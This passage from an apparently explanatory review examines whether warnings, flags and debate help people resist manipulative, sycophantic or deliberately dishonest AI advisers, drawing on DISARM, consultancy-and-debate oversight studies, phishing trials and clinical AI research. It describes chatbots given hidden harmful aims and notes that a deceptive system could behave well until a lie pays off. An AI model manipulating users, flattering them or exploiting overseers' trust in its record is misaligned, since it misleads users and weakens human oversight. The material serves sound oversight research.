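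Measurement can't explain the whole contrast, though. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had an effect of 0.25, above every upper limit in the table. Warnings about persuasion, at least when this explicit, probably work better than the sycophancy labels tested so far.

### Flags during the conversation

A warning before the conversation leaves the user to work out which replies are manipulative. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface called DISARM that points out manipulative replies as they appear. The study had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful objective, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

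About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and showed them a short tutorial. From then on, it tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic with the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). When participants opened a tagged reply, DISARM highlighted the passage, named the tactic, and explained how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve.

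People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3. This difference of half a standard deviation is the largest effect on beliefs or attitudes in any of these experiments. People with DISARM were also less inclined to act on the advice, but both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs.

The flags were so accurate because the chatbot supplied them. Before each reply, it had to choose which tactic to use, if any, and which hidden aim to pursue, and DISARM displayed that choice. An overseer can't expect a system that is hiding its aims to disclose its choices this way.

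Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The team abandoned the detector and describes building a reliable one as an open problem.

The experiment included no deliberately false flags and no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have rejected good advice that was flagged. None of the 12 people in a preliminary study rejected a tag outright, and several said the tags matched what they had already sensed. That is encouraging if the tags are right, but people might accept wrong ones just as readily.

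False flags would be common in ordinary use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a detector flags 80% of the manipulative replies and 20% of the honest ones. It would produce 40 correct flags and 190 false ones. If users distrusted every flagged reply, they would reject almost five honest replies for each manipulative one.

It is also unclear how much the flags contributed, because people with DISARM also got a general warning, a lesson about manipulation and a description of the chatbot's hidden aims. A third group that saw only the opening notice would have shown how much the rest added. Orchinik and Rand found a 46% reduction from a general warning alone, though with a different chatbot and different topics.

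The timing of a warning may matter. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do, but people who had used DISARM still rated the chatbot's advice less favourably than those who had read it without flags. Learning the aim afterwards apparently didn't make up for the missing flags, although this result concerns ratings and not beliefs.

Smith and colleagues also analysed 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM. About 40% of the messages continued the conversation without resistance, 28% argued with the content and under 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who more often went along with the chatbot tended to shift further towards its objective. Challenging its motives was not reliably linked to the direction of the shift. These findings are only correlations. Without an equivalent analysis of the other group, they can't show whether the flags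 made people argue back more.

### Why flattery may be harder to resist

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy influences people through feelings that warnings don't change. People who saw the labels felt about as understood, validated and cared for by the chatbot as people who didn't. They also cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere. According to PsyPost, people in another experiment, by Rathje and colleagues, enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because they felt validated.

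But warnings can reduce influence that works through feelings. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the benefit of warnings did not vary significantly between factual and emotional appeals, or between political issues. DISARM, an interface that flagged flattery among other tactics, greatly reduced the chatbot's influence overall. Perhaps people can set aside an appeal to fear about housing more easily than praise for how they treated a friend. Researchers could test this with a chatbot that agrees with users in a warm or neutral tone, with and without a label.

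A second suggestion is that people think the warning applies to somebody else. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, in which people accept that others are biased but doubt that they are themselves. The sycophancy labels' general wording can't be the full explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, and it worked.

The wording may be more of a problem. The sycophancy label describes what the chatbot may do "even when you are wrong", and people in a dispute often think they are right, so they may not think the warning applies to them. They would also have trouble spotting sycophancy in the replies. Users can see a chatbot arguing one side of a political issue, as the warning described, but a sycophantic chatbot's agreement looks the same as agreement from one that assessed the dispute fairly and sided with the user. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*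 (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues in which users were unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happened.

Ibrahim and colleagues also wonder whether labels give people a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more. One of the two studies they cite, the Estonian experiment with a short lesson about ChatGPT, is poor support for this because students who had the lesson rejected more of ChatGPT's solutions, both correct and wrong.

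It may also matter whether users can already think of opposing arguments. Most people in Orchinik and Rand's experiments heard a case against their own view, so they probably had some objections in mind. By contrast, someone describing a quarrel to a sycophantic chatbot gets more reasons for their own side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment on such conflicts, found that sycophantic replies were less likely than non-sycophantic ones to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

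A user who completely discounts such replies returns to their original opinion, still without the other person's side of the story. A label can reduce some of the chatbot's influence without giving users the information it left out. Even the ideal users in Chandra and colleagues' model were only partly protected, although they knew exactly how sycophantic replies worked. In Enke's experiment with hidden numbers, a reminder to think about the missing evidence halved people's neglect of it. A similar label might prompt users to consider how the other person would describe the conflict.

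There is some evidence against this explanation too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued for its assigned policy regardless of participants' views, so some people already agreed with it, but they found no sign that the effect of disclosure depended on initial support. DISARM's users had chosen topics they felt unsure about, so they may have had few objections ready, although the flags could have supplied some. The lack of an opposing argument still seems the most promising explanation, because it fits both the missing perspectives in sycophantic replies and the labels' weak effect on willingness to repair a relationship. But none of these experiments tested it directly.

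### Chatbots that always pushed

The chatbots in the other experiments, like Orchinik and Rand's, tried to influence people in every conversation, so none of these experiments measured whether warned people also resist sound arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, so some of its arguments may have been sound. The people who moved only 6 points might have ignored misleading arguments, accurate ones or both.

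The sycophancy experiment has a similar problem. Ibrahim and colleagues counted it as an improvement when people felt less in the right or more willing to apologise. But the conflicts were ambiguous, and some participants had probably behaved reasonably. The chatbot was correct to agree with those participants, and a label that made them doubt its agreement would have been harmful.

People who resist a sycophantic chatbot can also lose useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 situations. The AI flattered them and disproportionately offered considerations that supported their initial leanings. Yet on average its advice moved people away from those leanings, contrary to what most experts he surveyed had predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. Schwardmann concludes that the information in the advice generally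 outweighed the sycophancy, so a warning that led people to ignore the advice entirely could leave them worse informed.

The experiment that comes closest to testing a benign persuader used a tutorial instead of a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people either watched a video on the history of AI or took a tutorial in which they played a language model going through training and saw examples of how such models persuade and manipulate. Participants then used a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended hotels.

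The tutorial cut the chatbot's odds of success by 42% overall, and the chatbot succeeded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which looks like general resistance. But among people who did pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.45) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that people responded differently to ethical and malicious requests. However, the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who was willing to pay. There is also no correct answer to whether someone should donate, so even refusing the charity appeal can't be counted as a false alarm.

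A better test would use questions with known answers and give some people a slanted chatbot and others an honest one, with only some people in each group receiving a warning. A warning that just made people more distrustful would reduce the influence of both chatbots, while one that helped them tell slanted answers from honest ones would reduce only the slanted chatbot's influence.

Orchinik and Rand find it somewhat reassuring that their warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. But a person can keep the same opinion of AI in general and still dismiss everything a chatbot says in one conversation. In other experiments too, changes in trust did not match changes in influence. The sycophancy labels lowered trust without clearly reducing influence. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the tutorial and the history video, but people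 who had taken the tutorial were harder to persuade.

A more forceful warning may sometimes also lower general trust in AI assistants. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, this trust was lower in both groups after participants learned of the chatbot's hidden aim. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM.

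## Oversight experiments whose judges know the model may argue for a falsehood

Unlike the experiments on manipulative chatbots, research on scalable oversight uses an adviser that is sometimes honest. The questions have known answers, and the adviser argues for the right one in some sessions and a wrong one in others, so researchers can count how often judges reject false advice and how often they reject true advice.

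The judges generally know that the advice may be false, so these experiments have no unwarned group for comparison. They measure how many errors people still make after a warning, but not how many the warning prevented.

### How consultancy and debate work

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered hard questions, each with two possible answers, about science-fiction stories they had not read. In consultancy, the judge exchanged messages with one expert who could read the whole story. The researchers assigned this expert the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the expert tried to persuade the judge in either case. The expert could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. On each turn the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either asked for another round or ended the session.

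In debate, two experts who both had the story argued for opposing answers. They wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns replying to each other and to the judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to oversee AI, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an expert who faces an equally able opponent does best by telling the truth.

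These judges had about as full a general warning as possible. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and experts, so they knew from experience how someone argues for a wrong answer. They also learned the right answer after every session. But during a session, they were not told whether the consultant was honest.

General suspicion has less effect in a debate than with a single consultant. A judge who grows more suspicious of a consultant can reject more of the advice, but one who grows equally suspicious of both debaters still has to accept one of their answers. The judge instead gets warnings from each debater about particular claims the other has made. One debater is defending a falsehood, so the judge still has to decide whom to believe, but the honest debater has both the knowledge and the motive to find the other side's weakest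 claim.

### What suspicion cost in the honest cases

In the 2023 experiment, judges advised by human consultants gave the right answer in 74% of sessions. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, the judges must have accepted about 88% of the honest advice. When the consultant was GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, judges were right in 87% of the dishonest cases but only 74% of the honest ones.

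In the table, a flag means the judge rejected the consultant's answer. The last two columns apply the same rates to 1,000 pieces of advice, 100 of them false.

| Consultant | False advice rejected | True advice rejected | d' | c | False advice caught (of 100) | True advice lost (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | about 12% | 1.43 | 0.46 | 60 | 108 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 26% | 1.77 | −0.24 | 87 | 234 |

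A rough calculation suggests that chance could easily explain the difference in d' but not the difference in c. So the judges were clearly more inclined to reject GPT-4 than to reject a human consultant, but not clearly better at telling when it was honest.

Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches the model in a clumsy lie has strong evidence against it, while a judge who catches nothing may keep doubting it. GPT-4 also argued poorly for the truth. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human consultants did, and about a quarter of what it quoted was repeated. A suspicious judge will reject honest advice that comes with so little evidence.

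Judges who expected only one piece of advice in ten to be false would presumably reject less of it. The last two columns show what would happen if they were as suspicious in ordinary work as they were in the experiment. They would be right about 852 times in 1,000 with the human consultants and 753 times with GPT-4, compared with 900 times if they accepted everything.

The judges were also overconfident. The researchers scored the probabilities the judges gave, penalizing confident mistakes heavily and each extra round slightly. With either kind of consultant, the average judge would have scored better by calling both answers equally likely at the start and stopping there.

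When judges reached the wrong answer in consultancies with human consultants, 52% of the time they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A warning can prompt judges to ask more questions, but the consultant still decides which passages to show.

Debates between people did better, with judges right 84% of the time. In nearly half of the judges' errors, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence. In a quarter of the errors, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Debates between two copies of GPT-4 did no better than consultancy with it (78% compared with 80%), perhaps because GPT-4 was as weak at exposing a lie as at telling one.

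### Debate with stronger models

These figures for GPT-4 are out of date, because later models argue much better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with a later version, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were wrong 40% of the time, so having a consultant helped even though it argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions.

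The judges were probably better than most overseers. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best. The judges also knew which quotations the software had verified and were told to trust only those.

In further tests with a language model as the judge, more persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts because the extra skill helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. More persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate. If people respond the same way, judges who have been warned will make more errors as models get better at arguing, unless someone argues the other side.

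Accuracy was lower under both procedures in an experiment whose judges already had opinions, but it was still about ten points higher after debate than after consultancy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after three rounds with GPT-4o, which cited sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after.

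Despite the small change under consultancy, the way people judged shifted a lot. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, so we can compare judges' verdicts before and after the conversation. Before it, judges disagreed with 61% of the false positions the consultant was about to defend and 38% of the true ones. Afterwards, they rejected only 37% of the false positions and 16% of the true ones. The conversation barely improved their ability to tell true from false (d' rose from 0.58 to 0.67), but it made them readier to accept whatever the consultant said (c rose from 0.01 to 0.66), which is the opposite of blanket distrust.

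The judges with mainstream views were affected most. After consultancy, they rejected 29% of the false positions, while the sceptics rejected 47%. Both groups rejected a similar share of the true positions (14% and 18%). Perhaps people who distrust official views on COVID-19 are also warier of a confident chatbot, but the two groups surely differed in other ways too.

### Debate without a source text to quote

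*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. For each question, people chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

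Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who had a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. About a fifth of each group switched from the false statement to the true one, but 22.5% of the consultancy group switched from the true statement to the false one, compared with 4.3% of the debate group.

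Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy slipped. People who had read a debate were right more often when they were confident. Their verdicts were correct 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75, compared with 61% overall.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give and so had more errors to correct. It finished at 57.6%, only a little above guessing. By a rough calculation, neither that lead over guessing nor the nine-point lead over the consultancy group is statistically significant. In two other groups, who read a debate before discussing it with others, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither rise was significant after correction for the number of tests.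 Accuracy rose in all three groups, so debate probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

Judges were right after 84% to 88% of the better debates about stories, where they could rely on verified quotations. They were right after 70% of the debates with cited sources and 58% of the debates in Carro and colleagues' main debate group, where the debaters had no source text to quote. The questions and people also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the checking rule, because quotations make arguments easier to check. In all four cases, though, judges were right nine or ten percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy, so an opponent's objections may have helped about as much without verified quotations.

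### Deferring to a model that is usually right

A consultant that lies half the time is useful for research but unlike most products. Recchia and colleagues wanted a more realistic rate of false answers, so they used models that gave their best answers. They warned people only that these answers were usually but not always correct.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions so that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants answered alone, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by copying the model's direct answers.

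Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. They therefore went against about 38% of its wrong answers and, subtracting from the overall accuracy, about 18% of its right ones, which gives a d' of about 0.60. Even that overstates their ability to detect the model's errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had supported the right answer during the conversation and the participant needed only to agree. In 40 others, participants had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. A more consistent model would give them fewer chances to do so.

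A better warning could have helped these people very little. With a d' of 0.60 and a quarter of the answers wrong, the signal detection formulas give a best possible accuracy of 75.3%, barely above the 75% they would have got by copying every answer. To do much better than the model, they would have needed more evidence or more knowledge, not just a well-chosen threshold.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people did well by answering what they already knew and copying the model on the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every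 question its overseer can.

### Seeing the case for both answers

Half of the participants in the first study read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it. This resembles a single-round debate. People who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not when the model's direct answer was wrong, and the researchers found no corresponding loss of accuracy when it was right.

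The benefit is much smaller in the overall figures because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. If the arguments made no difference when the model was right, a four-point gap overall would mean a gap of about 16 points when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned the separate analysis of wrong answers, so it needs repeating.

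People's stated probabilities showed a less favourable result. Those who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, but they did not hold back significantly more when it was wrong. Since the model was right three times out of four, this caution made their probabilities less accurate on average. Perhaps the arguments lowered people's confidence in the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but led them to reject it mainly when it was wrong. If so, an employer who uses only the verdicts would see an improvement, but one who also relies on stated confidence might not.

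The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible bonus, which made no significant difference. The bonus depended on whether another model could improve by imitating a participant's questions, not on the participant's own answers, so this result is weak evidence about whether paying overseers for accuracy would help.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 per question. They rated their confidence at the start, again after reading an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research, in which they could not use AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

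Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into to check its answer. The lists didn't help. Freelancers who received one were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 74% of the time. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so many people may have spent their time on unhelpful ones.

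Reading a wrong answer raised people's confidence in it. Their confidence in wrong answers rose again after they did their research, even though the research should have exposed some of the mistakes. Confidence rose after the research even in a second wave of the study, where people earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. Someone who looks up a Lojban word and finds that the model translated it correctly may feel surer of the conclusion, even if the mistake lies in another step of the explanation. In the checking rule, q was low for each such search, but people treated a search that found no error as if q were high.

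Another explanation is that online sources misled them. GPT-4 may have answered incorrectly on the questions where those sources are confusing, so even an unbiased person might have found support for the same wrong answer. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare how people do on those questions when they see the model's answer before researching and when they do the same research without it.

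A comparison group of ten people worked without AI and averaged 73% correct, practically the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of the people with the AI clustered around 74%, close to the 75% they would have got by accepting all its answers. GPT-4's answers may therefore have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, although ten people are too few to be sure.

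If so, an employer could ask capable overseers to do their own research before they see the output. This is only practical for questions with short answers, though, because overseers can't review a long report without reading it.

### What feedback changes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from an adviser's record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with a language model and answered those five again.

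The instructions called the model "an advisor", gave a general warning that it "may not always be correct" and asked participants to think critically. The consent form mentioned that the study involved some deception, but nobody told participants that the researchers had assigned the model its answers, or that it had permission to lie. These participants therefore knew less than the judges in Michael's consultancies, who knew that half of the consultants were dishonest.

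In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. On the fifth question, the model always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants it persuaded.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
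|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, adviser right half the time | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, adviser right half the time | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct, adviser wrong | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct, adviser wrong | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Four false answers in a row did not significantly reduce people's reliance on the model, even when they had just read that it might be wrong.

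The two lower rows come from an experiment in which the fifth piece of advice was always false, so anyone who followed it was misled. When the adviser had always been wrong before, feedback cut the share of people misled from 48% to 21%, but when the adviser had always been right, feedback raised that share from 38% to 67%. Feedback taught people how reliable the adviser had been, which did not help them judge the fifth piece of advice. A deceptive system that behaves well until a lie is worth telling would therefore benefit if people received accurate feedback on its record.

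When participants were unsure, they did not reject false answers more often than true ones. On the fifth question in the first experiment, they rejected 18% of false answers and 24% of true ones. In a later experiment with GPT-5, where participants were fairly confident of their original answers, they rejected 37% of false answers and 22% of true ones, a d' of about 0.44. This is not far from the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the consultancy-style experiments.

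People without feedback did notice some falsehoods. In the experiment behind the two lower rows, when they disagreed with the adviser in the first four conversations, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. They resisted about half of the false arguments but did not become warier of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. An overseer who rejects several bad outputs in a row may likewise need someone to confirm the rejections before concluding that the system is unreliable.

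Trust also started high, so a good record could raise it only a little, and feedback worked mainly by lowering it after errors. GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people the first time it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers in the same experiment.

Participants in these experiments received immediate feedback and had no reason to doubt it. A workplace overseer may wait months to learn whether an output was good, or never find out, unless the employer mixes in outputs of known quality. Most participants were students with no financial incentive to answer correctly, and five short conversations are a small sample of an adviser's behaviour. People might learn more slowly or more thoroughly over a year of work with one system.

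Even with accurate feedback, people did not work out why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, people who had seen it fail four times rated how likely two explanations were on a seven-point scale. They gave an average of 5.7 to honest mistakes and 5.9 to an instruction to argue for wrong answers. The model could have answered the questions correctly and was misleading them on purpose.

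## Warnings in workplaces and in law

Participants in most of the experiments so far met a bad output every few minutes. In many jobs faults are much rarer, and the same warning stays in place for years. Field trials of warnings about AI under these conditions are hard to find, but employers have run large trials of warnings about phishing emails, which are made to look like messages from a colleague, a bank or an IT department to get people to click a link or give away a password.

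### Training staff to expect deceptive emails

In these trials, a phishing email corresponds to a bad AI output, and clicking its link corresponds to a miss. Reporting or ignoring a genuine email corresponds to a false alarm.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an eight-month trial run in 2023 at UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page. The page gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just received, and it was either plain text or an exercise with questions. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

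Averaged over the trial's ten emails, 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the training groups (a difference of 1.7 points before rounding). The choice of email mattered far more, since fewer than 2% of people clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password but 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. All employees also had to take a yearly security course, and those who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had finished it many months before.

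The effect on people who saw a training page was probably larger than 1.7 points. Only people who clicked saw one, so the training groups included many people who had not yet seen a page. About 10% of employees had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth. If 30% of a training group had already seen a page in an average month, and only they benefited, their click rate fell by nearly 6 points.

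Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had not. Ho and colleagues think the exercise may have taught them something, because people who completed the plain page showed no such improvement. But completing the exercise required answering every question, while completing the plain page took one click, so the people who finished the exercise may already have been more careful.

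The only mistake the trial counted was clicking on a phishing link. Ho and colleagues did not study reports of suspicious emails, because staff had several ways to make them, and their data did not cover how staff treated genuine emails. The lower click rate could therefore reflect better recognition of phishing or a slight reluctance to click on anything. If reluctance explained the whole reduction, about 57% of staff would still click a genuine link that 60% would normally follow. Hardly anyone would notice that change, but it would affect far more emails than the phishing did.

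Two other trials had less encouraging results for training. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) gave 12,049 employees of an American financial technology company a video course, with or without exercises, and then sent each a simulated phishing email. Another 462 employees received the email without taking a course beforehand. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent 14,733 employees of a large company eight simulated emails each over 15 months. Half the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. Separately, two thirds saw a warning at the top of every simulated email, either a short note that it looked suspicious or a longer one with reasons.

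The table shows the share of simulated emails that led to a click. The rates for Lain and colleagues' trial assume groups of equal size.

| Trial | What staff received | Clicks without it | Clicks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training page after a click | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Rozema and Davis | Course before the test | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| Lain and colleagues | Training page after falling for an email | 5.2% | 6.1% |
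| Lain and colleagues | Short warning on the email | 10.1% | 3.6% |
| Lain and colleagues | Warning with reasons on the email | 10.1% | 3.3% |

Rozema and Davis's title is too strong for their result, because their untrained group was so small. A rough 95% interval for the course's effect on the click rate runs from a 2-point drop to a 3.5-point rise, which includes the benefit found in San Diego.

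In Lain and colleagues' trial, the training page significantly increased clicks. Of the people who remembered the page in a later questionnaire, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. The questionnaire had only 151 complete answers, but a false sense of security would explain the increase. A later trial by the same group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training. According to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned of consequences worked as well, which suggests the reminder helped people more than the content of the lesson.

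In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns involving 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, a click followed by a training page still seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1 to 7 percentage points. Hydari and colleagues suspect that failing without consequences emboldens some people. But because every click led to a training page, the data can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click.

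### A warning on the suspect email

The warnings on the emails themselves cut clicks by about two thirds, far more than any of the training did. Adding reasons to the warnings made no significant difference. Each warning was about one doubtful email, and decision theory predicts that this kind of warning helps most.

The company in the trial put warnings only on simulated phishing emails, so every warning was accurate. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have learned this. In ordinary use, an email program shows such a warning when a message looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, so some genuine emails would carry it too. The trial did not measure how many of those genuine emails staff would have ignored.

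The study by Lain and colleagues does give some idea of how often staff raise false alarms in ordinary work. Staff reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. Of these, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so at most 18% were attacks. But about 21,000 people had a button for reporting emails, and even if each had received only one genuine email per working day, they reported fewer than one in a thousand genuine emails. Lain and colleagues don't report whether warnings or training increased these false alarms.

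Reports also miss people who recognise a phishing email and delete it without reporting it. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7% clicked and 17% reported the email. At least 76% did neither, and it is unclear from these figures whether they had spotted the deception or never opened the message.

Laboratory experiments can measure both kinds of mistake. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, participants behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable because they were poor at telling phishing from genuine email. In one of the experiments, their performance did not appear to depend on whether they knew how common phishing was.

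### Rare faults and repeated warnings

People tend to miss things that they rarely find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

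Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that making targets rare mostly changed people's criterion, which is how much evidence they needed before reporting a target. People missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms, the opposite of what blanket distrust would produce. According to decision theory, people should require somewhat more evidence when targets are rare, but this becomes dangerous when a miss would do great harm, as in luggage screening, or when the overseer underestimates how common faults are.

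A warning can raise that estimate for a while, but experience will usually lower it again. Suppose a reviewer reads that 10% of a system's outputs are bad and gives this as much weight as having found two faults in 20 outputs herself. She then reviews 200 outputs and finds one fault. Her estimate falls to 3 in 220, or 1.4%, well below the 5% at which checking was worthwhile in the earlier example. If faults are that rare, she is right to check less. But she also counts every fault she misses as a good output, so a system that deceives her successfully makes the warning seem exaggerated.

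Employers could respond by repeating the warning, but people stop noticing a message they see constantly, which psychologists call habituation. In a three-week field experiment by Anthony Vance and colleagues, users became much less likely to heed security warnings on their phones. The decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In Lain and colleagues' trial, phishing warnings appeared only eight times in 15 months, so the trial provides little evidence about warnings that people see every day. A line under every chatbot answer is an extreme case, because it never changes and is the same for every answer.

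Alarm fatigue, by contrast, develops because people learn that most alarms are false. Sánchez describes a test of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before any independent evaluation. In 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. An alert only about doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis, so a doctor who starts to ignore such alerts may be acting sensibly.

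The number of alerts also matters. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that doctors and nurses in primary care were about 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational, so the drop may partly reflect sicker patients and busier staff in visits with many reminders.

### Clinicians who know that AI makes mistakes

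Clinical research offers little direct evidence on warnings. The trial of physicians trained in AI literacy had no untrained group, and none of the main studies in Sánchez's review both randomly assigned clinicians to get a warning and then gave them wrong advice.

A warning could also do harm where clinicians already make too little use of good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, although they did not test this. If they did dismiss them, telling them to be more sceptical could have led them to dismiss even more.

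Long use of AI may also weaken the skills needed to check it. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those performed without AI in the three months after. Other changes between the two periods could explain the drop. If AI caused it, then q, the chance that a check finds a fault, can fall over time, and a warning would not restore it.

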